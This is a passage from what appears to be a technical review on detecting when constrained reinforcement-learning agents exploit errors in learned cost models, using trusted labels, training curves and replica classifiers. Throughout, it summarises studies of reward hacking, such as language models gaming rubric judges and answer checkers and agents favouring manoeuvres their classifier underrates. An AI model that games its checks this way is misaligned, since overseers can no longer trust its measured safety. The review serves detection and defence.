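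Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption could fail if the accepted region is biased towards places with poor coverage. When they checked it on 1,000 random out-of-sample points, coverage was close to the target, but the solver had not chosen those points. Their test on actual solutions is more persuasive. Across 100 versions of the methane reactor problem, at least 90 per cent of their method's solutions were truly feasible, whichever type of model they used.

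Thind and colleagues ran the same method on the same reactor and found violations in 33 per cent of problems at the method's published setting. They used a different model and solver, and designed two of their five families of objectives to steer the solver towards points where the learned constraint was comparatively lenient. The method's success therefore seems to depend on the objective, which is consistent with the counterexample, where the objectives alone determined the violation rate.

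### Labels from the trained agent

True-cost labels should come from states that the trained agent visits. An engineer can freeze the policy and the driver classifier, run new episodes and label them. The cost gap on these episodes is the one that matters for safety. It also helps to label some episodes in which the policy that collected the training data drives the same roads. If the gap is equally large there, the roads or the labelling standard may have changed, and the agent's choices may not be the cause.

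Labels from an earlier, safer policy are no substitute for labels from the current one. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a controller has to keep a position above zero. Its model predicts that a positive input raises the position, when it actually lowers it. The calibration runs use a constant input of −0.3, which raises the position and is always safe. The conformal margin computed from these runs, about 1.34, is meant to make the new controller more cautious, but it makes the controller apply a positive input of at least 0.84, which pushes the position below zero with probability 1. This example involves a model of motion, not cost, but a cost margin fitted to one policy's errors can mislead in the same way when it changes the policy.

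Their remedy is to recalibrate on the current policy's own trajectories after each update, and to add an allowance for how much the error could grow under the next policy. Computing the allowance requires bounds on how sharply the system and the policy respond to changes. The allowance can also become very large over long episodes, because the general bound grows exponentially with time.

Selected-risk calibration, the method of Thind and colleagues, draws a fresh set of optimisation problems, solves each one with a fixed margin, and counts how many decisions are truly unsafe. They wanted a violation rate of at most 12 per cent. Because they were testing 40 margins and wanted at most a 5 per cent chance of certifying any that exceeded this rate, they certified a margin only if at most 19 of 300 decisions (6.3 per cent) were unsafe. On new problems, the 22 certified margins they rechecked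 had violation rates of 5 per cent or less, and the eight rejected margins they rechecked had rates between 13 and 20 per cent.

A separate experiment, without the certification step, tested whether such labels also help to shape the margin. Thind and colleagues fitted a correction to errors on held-out inputs, on returned decisions and near the limit, and compared it with seven other methods that gave up about as much of the objective. The correction had no more violations than the other method in 57 of 62 comparisons, and significantly fewer in 53. When they gave the method of Ovalle and colleagues the same extra labels, its violation rate on the methane reactor fell from 33 to 12 per cent, against 7 per cent for the correction. On the water network, the extra labels barely helped that method. The correction still had violations in 42 per cent of the methane problems when it gave up the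 least of the objective.

### Using the same labels twice

Labels from the agent's own episodes are expensive, so engineers will be tempted to use them for more than one purpose. Suppose an engineer saves 20 checkpoints (copies of the policy from different stages of training), labels 50 episodes from each, and keeps the one with the fewest violations. If every checkpoint truly violates the limit in 10 per cent of episodes, the chosen checkpoint's measured rate will average only about 3 per cent. This is the optimizer's curse again, now affecting the labels meant to detect it. The same thing happens if the engineer tries many thresholds for predicted cost and reports the best one's violation rate on the labels used to choose it.

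Thind and colleagues avoid this by using separate problems to tune the candidate margins, to choose among them and to certify the chosen one. For a single certificate, choosing among five candidates took 1,500 checks of the true constraint, and certifying the chosen one took 300. For a driving agent, the split should be by episode, because neighbouring steps of one drive are nearly identical and putting them in different sets would leak information between sets.

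Prinster and colleagues deal with the same bias by making the choice of policy part of the calibration. Their search starts from the safe policy, loosens the cap in small steps and stops at the first step where estimated risk is too high. It therefore can't select a looser policy past that point that looks safe by luck. The risk level they guarantee can still exceed the target by an amount that depends on how far the stopping point moves when one calibration example changes.

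Engineers may also want to add the labelled states to the cost model's training data. This is often sensible, but those states can then no longer be used to test the model. The agent will adapt to the retrained model and may visit different states, so the next check needs new episodes.

### Noise can produce the same collapse

If coverage is good on random states and poor on the agent's states, and nothing else differs between the two sets, then selection has occurred. This difference in coverage does not show whether the agent selected noise or a blind spot. The counterexample in the square is a blind spot, because the model lacks $u$, but noise alone can produce the same difference.

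In the earlier example of policies with noisy cost predictions, the errors had a standard deviation of 5 and no shared component. Covering 90 per cent of random policies then requires a margin of 6.4, which lowers the limit on predicted cost from 25 to 18.6. Of the policies predicted at exactly 18.6, only about 68 per cent have a true cost within the original limit. If the agent picks the most rewarding of 100 such policies, with the same correlation of 0.5 between reward and true cost, the chance that its pick is within that limit drops to about 19 per cent, close to the worst result of Thind and colleagues.

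Repeating the experiment with retrained models doesn't show whether the solver exploits noise or a blind spot if the solver also runs a new search each time. Thind and colleagues retrained their neural network for every repetition, and coverage of the returned decisions fell below 90 per cent each time. The networks may all have shared a blind spot, or the solver, which searched each network separately, may have found different chance errors in each. Telling these apart would require scoring the decisions returned with one network on the others.

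## What does the gap between predicted and true cost show as training proceeds?

Labelling a finished agent's episodes measures the cost gap only once. Repeating the measurement during training gives a curve that shows when the gap opened and whether it is still growing. Most published curves of this kind come from language models trained against judges or answer checkers, so they apply to constrained agents only by analogy.

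### A protocol for tracking the gap

An engineer could adapt the protocol in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained language models to answer medical and science questions, using rewards from a training judge, a cheap language model that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, the model being trained answered a set of test questions, and both the training judge and a stronger judge graded its answers. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so the researchers could afford it for periodic checks but not for training. Trusted labels of true cost are usually scarce because they are also expensive.

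For a constrained agent, the protocol has four steps:

1. Decide in advance when to save checkpoints, and include the initial policy.
2. Freeze each checkpoint and run new episodes on the same set of roads, sampling actions as in training.
3. Score every episode with both the driver classifier and trusted labels.
4. Plot mean predicted cost, mean true cost and mean reward, each with a 95 per cent interval.

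Some systems, like the one Chirra and colleagues built, keep retraining the cost model while the agent learns. The gap could then shrink because the classifier improved, not because the agent became safer. To separate the two, the engineer can save every version of the driver classifier and score each agent checkpoint with both the classifier version that trained it and the final version.

Counting individual mistakes also helps, because the cost gap is zero if the classifier misses ten unsafe steps in an episode and raises ten false alarms. Yang and colleagues therefore track the share of criteria that the training judge credits but the stronger judge rejects. For a cost model, the equivalent is the share of steps that the driver classifier rates as safe but the trusted label marks as unsafe.

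### Why predicted cost stays flat

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the training judge's score and the stronger judge's score both rose at first, but later the stronger judge's score fell while the training judge's kept rising. A constrained run looks different because the training algorithm holds predicted cost near the limit.

The PID Lagrangian method, one of the two algorithms whose critics Gao and colleagues examined, shows how this happens. It sets the penalty weight to

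$$\lambda = \max(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial) ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the measured cost minus the limit, $I$ is a running total of $\Delta$ that can't fall below zero, $\partial$ is the latest increase in cost (zero if cost fell), and the three $K$s are constants. A positive penalty can settle only when cost equals the limit, because otherwise $I$ keeps changing. If the measured cost comes from a learned model, the algorithm will hold predicted cost at 25 whatever happens to true cost.

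The signal to look for is a rise in true cost while predicted cost stays constant. Suppose predicted cost is 25 at both step 100 and step 400, while true cost rises from 28 to 34. The run would look well behaved on a plot of predicted cost alone. Reward will probably rise over the same period, either because the car drives better or because it takes risks that the classifier misses, and only true cost can distinguish the two. Early in training, predicted cost may still be climbing towards the limit, and true cost will usually climb with it, so the comparison should start once predicted cost has settled.

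### Keeping critic error out of the curve

Gao and colleagues plotted their critics' estimates minus the true discounted cost. Their agents received exact costs and had no cost model, so these curves are not cost gaps, though they are easy to mistake for them. Underestimation appears below zero, the opposite sign to a cost gap. The curves were consistently below zero with both PID Lagrangian and CPO (constrained policy optimization, which limits how far each update can move the policy).

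The bias builds up through the critic's update rule. In the simplest version, after a step with cost $c$, the critic moves its estimate towards

$$c + \gamma \min_{a'} Q_C(s',a') ,$$

where $Q_C(s',a')$ is its current estimate of the future cost of taking action $a'$ in the next state $s'$. The minimum favours estimates that are too low, and the result becomes an input to later updates. Suppose this lowers the estimate by only 0.01 each time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value in these experiments, the accumulated bias $B$ satisfies $B = 0.99\,(B + 0.01)$, which gives $B = 0.99$. That is a lot, because a total cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps has a discounted value of only about 2.5. Many algorithms don't take an explicit minimum. When cost is over the limit, however, they shift the policy towards actions with a low estimated cost, which has much the same effect.

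Gao and colleagues propose a remedy called MICE, which stores unsafe states from recent episodes and assigns an extra cost to states that resemble them. The size of this extra cost depends on how far the critic's estimates have been from the measured cost. In four tasks where a simulated robot has to run below a speed limit, they report no constraint violations during training. In navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, they report far fewer violations than with the original algorithms, at a similar or higher reward. They show these results as learning curves averaged over six runs, without a table of violation rates, so the improvement is hard to quantify. Fixed extra costs worked less well. They lowered reward, and an extra cost of 5 led to more frequent violations than one of 3.

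An engineer with a learned cost model can have both problems at once. They separate as follows:

$$\text{true} - \text{critic} = (\text{true} - \text{predicted}) + (\text{predicted} - \text{critic}) .$$

The first term on the right is the cost gap, and the second is critic error. All the quantities need the same discounting. Comparing a critic's estimate of 2.5 with an undiscounted true cost of 25 would give a difference of 22.5 even if both numbers were right.

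### Steady gaps

A gap can exist from the first checkpoint and never grow. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small language models to write short Python programs, rewarding any program that passed its tests. One group trained with the original tests, about three per task, which accept some wrong programs. The other trained with about 105 additional tests per task instead. Each group had five runs of 400 steps on the same 250 tasks.

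The models with the weaker tests received 8.37 percentage points more training reward than the others. On held-out tasks, where Zhang scored both groups with the additional tests, they did only 0.20 points worse, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse. The share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests barely changed, from 14.5 per cent in the first quarter of training to 15.2 per cent in the last. Zhang also found no growth after continuing training to 800 steps.

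Zhang also sampled programs from the untrained models and kept those that passed the weaker tests but failed the additional ones. In 9 of 11 recurring cases, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as among the trained models' wrongly rewarded ones. In those cases, the weaker tests let through mistakes that the models already made before training, and training had not made them more common. This is why the protocol includes the initial policy. If the untrained car already cuts into short gaps as often as the trained one, the agent hasn't learned to exploit the classifier.

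A constrained agent may be less likely to show such a steady gap. When a right and a wrong program both pass the tests, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the wrong one. By contrast, a dangerous overtaking manoeuvre that the classifier rates as safe usually gets the car to its destination sooner, so training tends to make it more common.

### Gaps that open during training

In Yang and colleagues' main medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72 per cent. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points over 600 steps. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) also found that exploitation of weak judges grew over training.

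Other gaps open more abruptly. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave a language model descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that tells them apart, such as "eastbound trains carry a red car". The checker only tested whether the answer assigned the right direction to each train, so a list of the eastbound trains also passed. A stricter checker renamed the trains first, which made such lists fail. The two checkers gave similar rewards for about 250 steps. Then the first checker's reward kept rising while the stricter checker's levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. When the same model was trained with the stricter checker in a second run, the gap stayed near zero. A similar control run is useful where a simulator can supply true cost, because it shows how much violation the training algorithm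 causes without a learned cost model.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared the rewards from several checkers of mathematical answers with the verdicts of a stronger model, GPT-4o. Some fine-tuned checkers were more accurate than off-the-shelf ones on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit in training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the rewards from a fine-tuned checker diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts around step 450, so a check that ended at step 400 would have missed the divergence.

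These step numbers aren't comparable across experiments because the models, tasks and training settings differ. Even within one experiment, the onset depends on its definition. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known preferences in a judge and dated the onset to the first step at which two smoothed measures passed their thresholds. The measures were the gap in reward and how often high-scoring answers contained the rewarded shortcut. Across six runs, the onset ranged from step 68 to step 478, and in two others the models never exploited the preference. The researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds, and in one run the onset varied from step 301 to step 443 depending on the pair. An engineer should therefore report a range for the onset, and should look for a change in behaviour as well as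 in the numbers.

### When the trusted labels are wrong

True-cost labels contain mistakes too. Suppose the people labelling an episode of 1,000 steps miss 10 per cent of the unsafe steps and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the safe ones. Their average total is then

$$1000 \times 0.01 + (1 - 0.01 - 0.10) \times \text{true cost} = 10 + 0.89 \times \text{true cost} .$$

Gupta and Joshi use the same formula, for single answers, to describe checkers that make random mistakes. An agent with a true cost of 25 would receive labels totalling about 32, which looks like a violation with a cost gap of 7 even if the driver classifier is perfect. The labels distort the trend much less. A rise in true cost from 28 to 34 appears as a rise from 34.9 to 40.3.

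For this reason Yang and colleagues interpret only the growth of their gap, not its size. They point out that a judge with a fixed bias shifts its whole curve by a constant, so it can't make one curve fall while the other rises. They acknowledge that this doesn't hold if the trusted judge's errors change with the policy. If a car starts to drive more at night and labellers misjudge distances in the dark, the labels could create a trend or hide one. A second, more careful labeller would test for this by labelling some episodes from both early and late checkpoints.

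In Zhang's experiment, the additional tests served as the trusted label, but an audit of all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests and failed the additional ones confirmed only 48 per cent as wrong. The others included correct programs that faulty tests had rejected. The first version of the audit had put the share of wrong programs at 69 per cent.

Trusted labels can also have the same defect as the cost model. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the list of criteria, while judges without the list preferred the original model. If the instructions to labellers never mention ambulances, the labels and the driver classifier may both assign zero cost to blocking one, and the measured gap would then be zero.

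### How many episodes to label

Costs vary a great deal between episodes, so small samples give ragged curves. Suppose the mean true cost is 28 at one checkpoint and 34 at another, and the standard deviation between episodes is 20. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an engineer needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 20^2}{6^2} \approx 175$$

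episodes from each checkpoint. With 50 episodes, the chance of detecting it is only about 32 per cent, so a flat-looking curve would mean little.

Comparing cost gaps instead of true costs can reduce the number of episodes needed. Heavy traffic in an episode tends to raise both predicted and true cost, so subtracting one from the other removes much of that variation. If both costs have a standard deviation of 20 and their correlation is 0.8, the gap per episode has a standard deviation of about 12.6.

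| Change to detect | Episodes per checkpoint, using true cost | Episodes per checkpoint, using the cost gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 698 | 280 |
| 6 | 175 | 70 |
| 10 | 63 | 26 |

The saving will shrink if the agent starts to exploit the classifier, because predicted and true cost then become less correlated.

Testing many checkpoints can also produce false positives. If an engineer compares 20 later checkpoints with the first, each at the 5 per cent level, on average one will look different by chance alone. It is better to choose one comparison before training, such as the first quarter of the run against the last, or to test for a trend across all checkpoints.

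More episodes from one training run provide more information about that agent, but not about whether another run would go the same way. Claims about a training method depend on the number of independent runs, so Zhang treats each run as one observation. With five pairs of runs, an exact one-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.031, even if all five pairs differ in the same direction.

### Choosing among checkpoints

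Keeping the checkpoint with the lowest measured cost introduces the same selection bias as keeping the one with the fewest violations. Larger samples reduce this bias but don't eliminate it. If 20 checkpoints all have a true cost of 34, the lowest measured average will be about 28.7 with 50 labelled episodes per checkpoint, and about 31.2 with 175.

Reporting only the best checkpoint also hides what happened afterwards. Huang and colleagues' results table gives the best checkpoint of each run, including runs in which they detected exploitation. Yang and colleagues report both the peak and the average over steps 400 to 600, and the average is far more informative. With the ordinary reward, their largest model peaked at 67.5 per cent on science questions but averaged 50.4 per cent over those steps. With a version of the reward that ignored a random half of the criteria at each step, it peaked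 at 69.8 per cent and averaged 57.4 per cent. Gupta and Joshi recommend publishing the final checkpoint alongside the best one, and measuring the checker's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

Stopping early at a safe checkpoint can still be sensible for deployment. The engineer should also keep the later checkpoints for diagnosis, because any exploitation is easiest to see there.

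### The same curve from noise or a blind spot

More search widens the gap even under noise alone, so a widening gap doesn't establish a blind spot. But in the earlier noise example, each tenfold increase in candidate policies added less to the gap than the one before. Training steps measure search only roughly because they don't correspond to a known number of candidates, so varying the search budget directly gives a cleaner comparison. If true cost rises well above the noise baseline, or its rise accelerates late in training, simple noise becomes a less likely explanation.

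Sudden growth in the gap doesn't rule out noise, because true cost would also jump if the car found one of this classifier's chance errors and then used it in every episode. A blind spot can make the gap grow gradually if the car follows ambulances in one episode out of 100 at first and one out of five by the end. A blind spot can also produce a steady gap. The weak tests in Zhang's experiment accepted the same wrong programs every time, and more runs with those tests would not have changed that.

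The engineer can use the curve to choose which episodes to examine. Episodes recorded just before and just after the onset of the gap differ mainly in what the agent learned in between, and the engineer can score them with replica classifiers without training the agent further.

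## Do independently trained classifiers make the same mistake?

Replica classifiers are trained separately on the same task and are not used to train the agent. An engineer can score the agent's episodes with them to measure how much of a cost gap they share. Most evidence on how replicas behave comes from reward models and language-model judges, so it applies to cost models only by analogy.

### Splitting the cost gap

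The engineer freezes the agent so that it can't adapt to the replicas, and records new episodes. The driver classifier and all the replicas score the same episodes, and trusted labels supply the true cost. The average cost gap then splits into two parts:

$$\text{true} - \text{driver} = (\text{replica mean} - \text{driver}) + (\text{true} - \text{replica mean}) .$$

The replicas' average prediction splits the cost gap into error peculiar to the driver classifier and error the replicas share with it. Suppose the driver classifier predicts a cost of 25, the replicas average 29 and the true cost is 34. The cost gap is 9 points, of which 4 (29 − 25) are peculiar to the driver classifier and 5 (34 − 29) are shared. If noise alone had caused the gap, the replicas would have averaged about 34.

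The replica mean has to leave out the driver classifier. The agent favoured states that this classifier underrated, so the classifier's score is no longer an unbiased sample of the scores that retraining could produce. With four replicas, including it would lower the mean from 29 to 28.2 and make the shared error appear to be 5.8.

The first part doesn't involve true cost, so the engineer can compute it on thousands of episodes without any labels. But the replicas may be stricter than the driver classifier on all drives. To check this, the engineer scores recorded drives that the agent didn't influence with both. If the replicas average 2 points more than the driver classifier on those drives, only 2 of the 4 points come from the agent's choices.

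The number of replicas limits the precision of the split. In the earlier noise example, the mean of four replicas had a standard error of 2.5, so a difference of 4 could easily be chance. With 25 replicas, the standard error falls to 1. Scoring more episodes doesn't help much, because each replica's mistakes are fixed once its training ends. If the replica mean happens to be 1 point too high, the split moves 1 point from shared error to the driver classifier's own error.

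A cruder test, which assumes nothing about the size of the errors, checks whether the driver classifier gives a lower score than every replica. If the agent's choices were unrelated to the driver classifier's errors, that classifier would be as likely as any replica to give the lowest score. With four replicas, this would happen by chance one time in five, so the engineer needs at least 19 replicas for a lowest score to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

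Two different situations can also produce the same average. Suppose the driver classifier misses nine unsafe steps in an episode. All the replicas might flag the same four steps and miss the same five, which would make those five a clear blind spot. Or each replica might flag a different four of the nine, which would make every step a mixture of noise and shared error. The replicas flag four steps and miss five on average in both cases, so the engineer should also count how many replicas flag each step.

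*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports how often nine language models were all right or all wrong when classifying 1,000 items. All nine were right on 290 items and wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, fewer than one unanimous mistake would be expected. In about half of the unanimous mistakes, the models wrongly answered "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5 per cent of the 1,000 items. This suggests that the models share a bias.

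### Twenty-five reward models

Researchers have made similar comparisons with reward models. A language model exploits a reward model by finding answers that the reward model scores too highly, much as a constrained agent finds manoeuvres whose cost its classifier underestimates. In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate parts of a dataset, then used one to train a language model and the other to evaluate it. The two scores diverged as the language model moved further from its starting point.

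Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, suspected that this comparison understated the problem because both reward models came from the same pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a network learns from general text. They pretrained five copies of a language model, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, again with different seeds, to predict which of two answers people prefer. This produced 25 reward models for each task and model size.

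The 25 reward models looked almost interchangeable on held-out data. For the largest size, accuracy at judging summaries of online posts averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Differences appeared when a language model wrote 64 summaries of each post, one reward model selected the one it scored highest, and the other reward models scored that summary.

| Reward model that scores the summary | Average score of a random summary | Average score of the pick from 64 |
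|---|---|---|
| The one that made the pick | 0.673 | 2.881 |
| Same pretraining, different fine-tuning seed | 0.673 | 2.631 |
| Different pretraining | 0.673 | 2.349 |

The model that made the pick scored it 0.53 higher than differently pretrained models did, but only 0.25 higher than models with the same pretraining, which shared the other 0.28 of the overestimate. An engineer who had only the models with the same pretraining would have mistaken that 0.28 for an error that every retrained model makes.

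The table contains no true scores, so 2.349 may also be too high. In a further experiment, Eisenstein and colleagues found errors that persisted when the pretraining changed. They used reinforcement learning to train language models against five differently pretrained reward models, one at a time and then all together. Lists made up about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. After training against three of the five reward models, or against the average of all five, about half of the answers contained lists. Models trained for quality wrote summaries twice as long as before, and models trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries that left out numbers.

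These runs suggest that an engineer could also train a separate agent against each replica and compare the agents' behaviour. If all of them learn to drive close behind ambulances, chance errors in one classifier are an unlikely explanation. The engineer would still need trusted labels to establish that the behaviour is dangerous, since separate agents will also converge on good driving.

### Five models trained on the same wrong labels

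The five reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) varied less. They used the same pretrained network and data, and differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples. A much larger reward model served as the ground truth. In one version, the researchers flipped 25 per cent of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

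They then picked the best of up to 12,500 answers using the mean of the five scores, the lowest of the five, or the mean minus a penalty for variance. With the flipped labels, using the mean to pick from more answers eventually lowered true reward, but using the other two rules did not. The lowest score can only protect against a bad answer if at least one model rates it poorly, so the five models must have disagreed about many of the bad answers that were selected by the mean. For cost models, the equivalent rule takes the highest predicted cost.

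Replicas that differ only in seed can also make noise look like a blind spot. All five models learned from the same flipped labels, so if several flips happened to favour one kind of answer, all five might overrate it. Comparing them would then suggest a blind spot, but the error would be noise, because a fresh set of labels would have had different flips.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic about ensembles. Using real human preferences, they found that taking the lowest score generally worked worse than other ways of combining models, and they still saw exploitation with five separately pretrained models. The difference in labels may explain part of the disagreement, because human labelers probably tend to repeat the same mistakes, while random flips produce errors with no pattern.

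### Why agreement can't measure shared error

The mathematics in Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, shows why replicas can't detect their own shared error. The paper is about judges of language-model answers, but the argument works equally well for costs. Let the prediction of replica $j$ be

$$\hat{c}_j = c + s + u_j ,$$

where $c$ is the true cost, $s$ is an error common to all $J$ replicas and $u_j$ is an error peculiar to one of them. In the simplest version, these errors average zero over the candidates and are independent of one another. Define disagreement $D$ as the average squared distance between the replicas' predictions and their own mean. Then

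$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(s) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad E[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u) .$$

The shared error $s$ doesn't appear in the formula for disagreement. It moves all the predictions by the same amount, along the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, and disagreement measures only movement at right angles to that direction. Four replicas that predict 28, 29, 29 and 30 agree much more closely than four that predict 19, 24, 34 and 39, but both sets average 29. If the true cost is 34, both averages are 5 too low.

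Afrin and Shihab also prove that no other statistic of the scores can measure the shared error. Adding any amount $h$ to the true cost and subtracting it from the shared error leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, predictions of 28, 29, 29 and 30 fit a true cost of 29 with no shared error just as well as a true cost of 34 that all four replicas underestimate. Telling these cases apart requires an outside label or an assumption about how the errors arise.

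Low disagreement therefore doesn't guarantee that a state is safe. If engineers program the car to slow down whenever its classifiers disagree, it will slow down for the short gap in front of the lorry but keep its speed near the ambulance. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest this could be common because the members of an ensemble often disagree near the boundary between good and bad examples, but may all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from their training data. Afrin and Shihab summarise earlier work by Gleave and Irving, which found that the uncertainty of an ensemble of reward models was only weakly related to its error.

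### How many votes a panel is worth

Correlated errors reduce the value of averaging, and the effective number of votes expresses by how much. If the errors of any two replicas have a correlation of $\rho$ and all the replicas are equally noisy, then

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho} .$$

The mean of $J$ correlated replicas is as accurate as the mean of $J_{\text{eff}}$ independent ones. Afrin and Shihab measured $J_{\text{eff}}$ for four reward models from three model families and got 1.56 on answers from one language model and 1.49 on answers from another. These values correspond to correlations of 0.52 and 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of reward models would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had a $J_{\text{eff}}$ of 2.18, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.07 to 2.31.

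In the simple model above, $\rho$ is also the share of each replica's error variance that comes from the common error. An engineer can therefore use it for diagnosis as well as to estimate the gain from averaging. With 1.5 effective votes, averaging four cost models would reduce the error variance by only a third, compared with three quarters if their errors were independent.

### When the label is the shared mistake

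The reward models may have less in common than the figure of 1.5 votes suggests. Afrin and Shihab had no true scores for these answers, so they measured every error against the scores of another reward model, which they had kept out of the panel. They prove that errors in such a label look exactly like a shared error. If the label is $c + \eta$ instead of the true score $c$, every replica's measured error changes by $-\eta$. This adds the variance of $\eta$ to the apparent shared variance but doesn't change the disagreement between replicas.

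Label noise can make independent errors look strongly correlated. If four replicas have completely independent errors and the label is as noisy as each of them, the measured errors will have a correlation of 0.5. The panel will then appear to be worth 1.6 votes, close to what Afrin and Shihab found. Their reward models may well share many errors, but that figure alone doesn't prove it.

Label errors affect only the second part of the cost gap. Random mistakes that average zero make the estimate of 5 points less precise without biasing it, but they also make it hard to tell which episodes contain the shared error. A consistent bias shifts the estimate. The error-prone labellers in the earlier example would add about 7 points of apparent shared error.

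A label can also fail to reveal a cost model's blind spot because it has the same one. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their trained language models with a large reward model trained on the same human preferences, and with a separate language model that had not been trained on them. The separate model detected more exploitation.

Afrin and Shihab propose using two labels to remove the random mistakes. For each episode, the engineer subtracts the replica mean from each label, then computes the covariance of the two differences across episodes. Suppose the true cost minus the replica mean has a variance of 9, and each labeller's mistakes have a variance of 16. With one labeller, the engineer measures a variance of 25. With two, the covariance is 9, because their independent mistakes cancel on average. The covariance still includes the noise left in the replica mean. The engineer can estimate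 that noise by dividing the average disagreement by $J-1$, then subtract it.

In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, the estimate from one label rose from 0.621 to 1.626 as the researchers added noise to the label, while the estimate from two labels stayed between 0.621 and 0.623. The two-label method requires the labels' errors to be unrelated to each other and to the replicas' errors. The simulation drew the label errors independently, but real labels may not meet this condition. Two people who follow the same incomplete instructions will probably overlook the same dangers. Labels from a simulator's record of near-collisions and from a person watching the video are a more promising pair. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as labels and found that the correlation between their rankings was 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

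They also tried to turn the two-label estimate into a certificate, a guaranteed limit on how far the selected answer's score could exceed its true quality. They tested it on school maths problems, where comparing an answer with the official solution gives an exact label. From 80 pairs of answers, the estimated variance was typically about 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. The certificate was uninformative in all 855 combinations of panel, scoring rule and search budget, because the limit was never lower than the largest error the scale allowed. The allowance shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs.

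### What to vary between replicas

The error replicas appear to share depends on what they have in common. The table ranks five possible changes, roughly from least to most revealing.

| What differs between replicas | Errors it can expose | Errors that still look shared |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Accidents of starting weights and data order | Anything the dataset teaches, including its chance patterns |
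| Data sample | Chance patterns in one set of drives and labels | Defects in how engineers collect, label or represent the data |
| Pretraining | Misleading associations from earlier training | Bad labels and missing inputs |
| Architecture | One network design's way of generalising, and missing inputs if the new design reads other sensors | Bad labels and situations absent from the data |
| Labellers and their instructions | The habits and omissions of one group of labellers | Missing inputs and situations absent from the data |

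Only the advantage of varying pretraining over varying the fine-tuning seed has direct experimental support here. Eisenstein and colleagues also compared the summaries that different ensembles picked from 64 candidates with ordinary summaries. An evaluator preferred the picks of an ensemble with different pretrainings in 90.0 per cent of cases, those of an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds in 87.3 per cent, and those of a single model in 85.3 per cent. A small cost model that starts from random weights has no pretraining to vary. The order of the other rows is a judgement and will differ between systems. Language models from different companies make correlated errors, which suggests that changing the architecture is probably less useful than it sounds if the new network reads the same inputs.

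A fresh data sample should be the starting point because it matches the definition of noise. Resampling the existing dataset with replacement requires no new data, but each resample contains about 63 per cent of the original examples, so the resamples still share many chance patterns. Dividing the dataset before any training avoids this overlap but leaves less data for every model, including the driver classifier.

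Once fresh-sample replicas have revealed a shared error, the engineer can locate its cause by changing one more thing at a time. Suppose the driver classifier predicts 25, fresh-sample replicas average 29, replicas with new labellers average 33 and the true cost is 34. Then 4 of the 5 points of shared error come from the original labellers or their instructions. The engineer should again check recorded drives, in case the new labellers are stricter about everything. None of the five changes exposes a situation missing from all the data. Finding one requires collecting drives in a different way or in different places.

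### Ensembles of cost critics

Ensembles are already common in constrained reinforcement learning, but they are usually made up of cost critics and are meant to counter the critics' own underestimates. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the critic's estimate with an upper confidence bound, a deliberately high estimate that allows for uncertainty. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, point out that errors in a reward critic are harmless if it still ranks actions correctly, whereas underestimating cost can make an unsafe policy appear to meet the limit.

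*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the highest of four critics' estimates so that a single low estimate can't make an action look safe. It calls the rule a heuristic. According to *BCPPO* (2026), disagreement among its critics measures how sensitive they are to their training data and optimisation, and doesn't guarantee safety. Critics may also agree too readily on unfamiliar samples. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) warns that its critics may lose their diversity on such samples because they learn from highly correlated gradients.

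Disagreement among critics can't reveal a blind spot in the cost model, because all the critics learn from the same step-by-step costs. If the driver classifier gives every step near an ambulance a cost of 0.04, each critic learns to add up those values, so the critics can agree perfectly even if 0.04 is wrong. An engineer who wants replicas of the cost model has to retrain the classifier and sum each copy's predictions over actual episodes.

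### Disagreement and directed search

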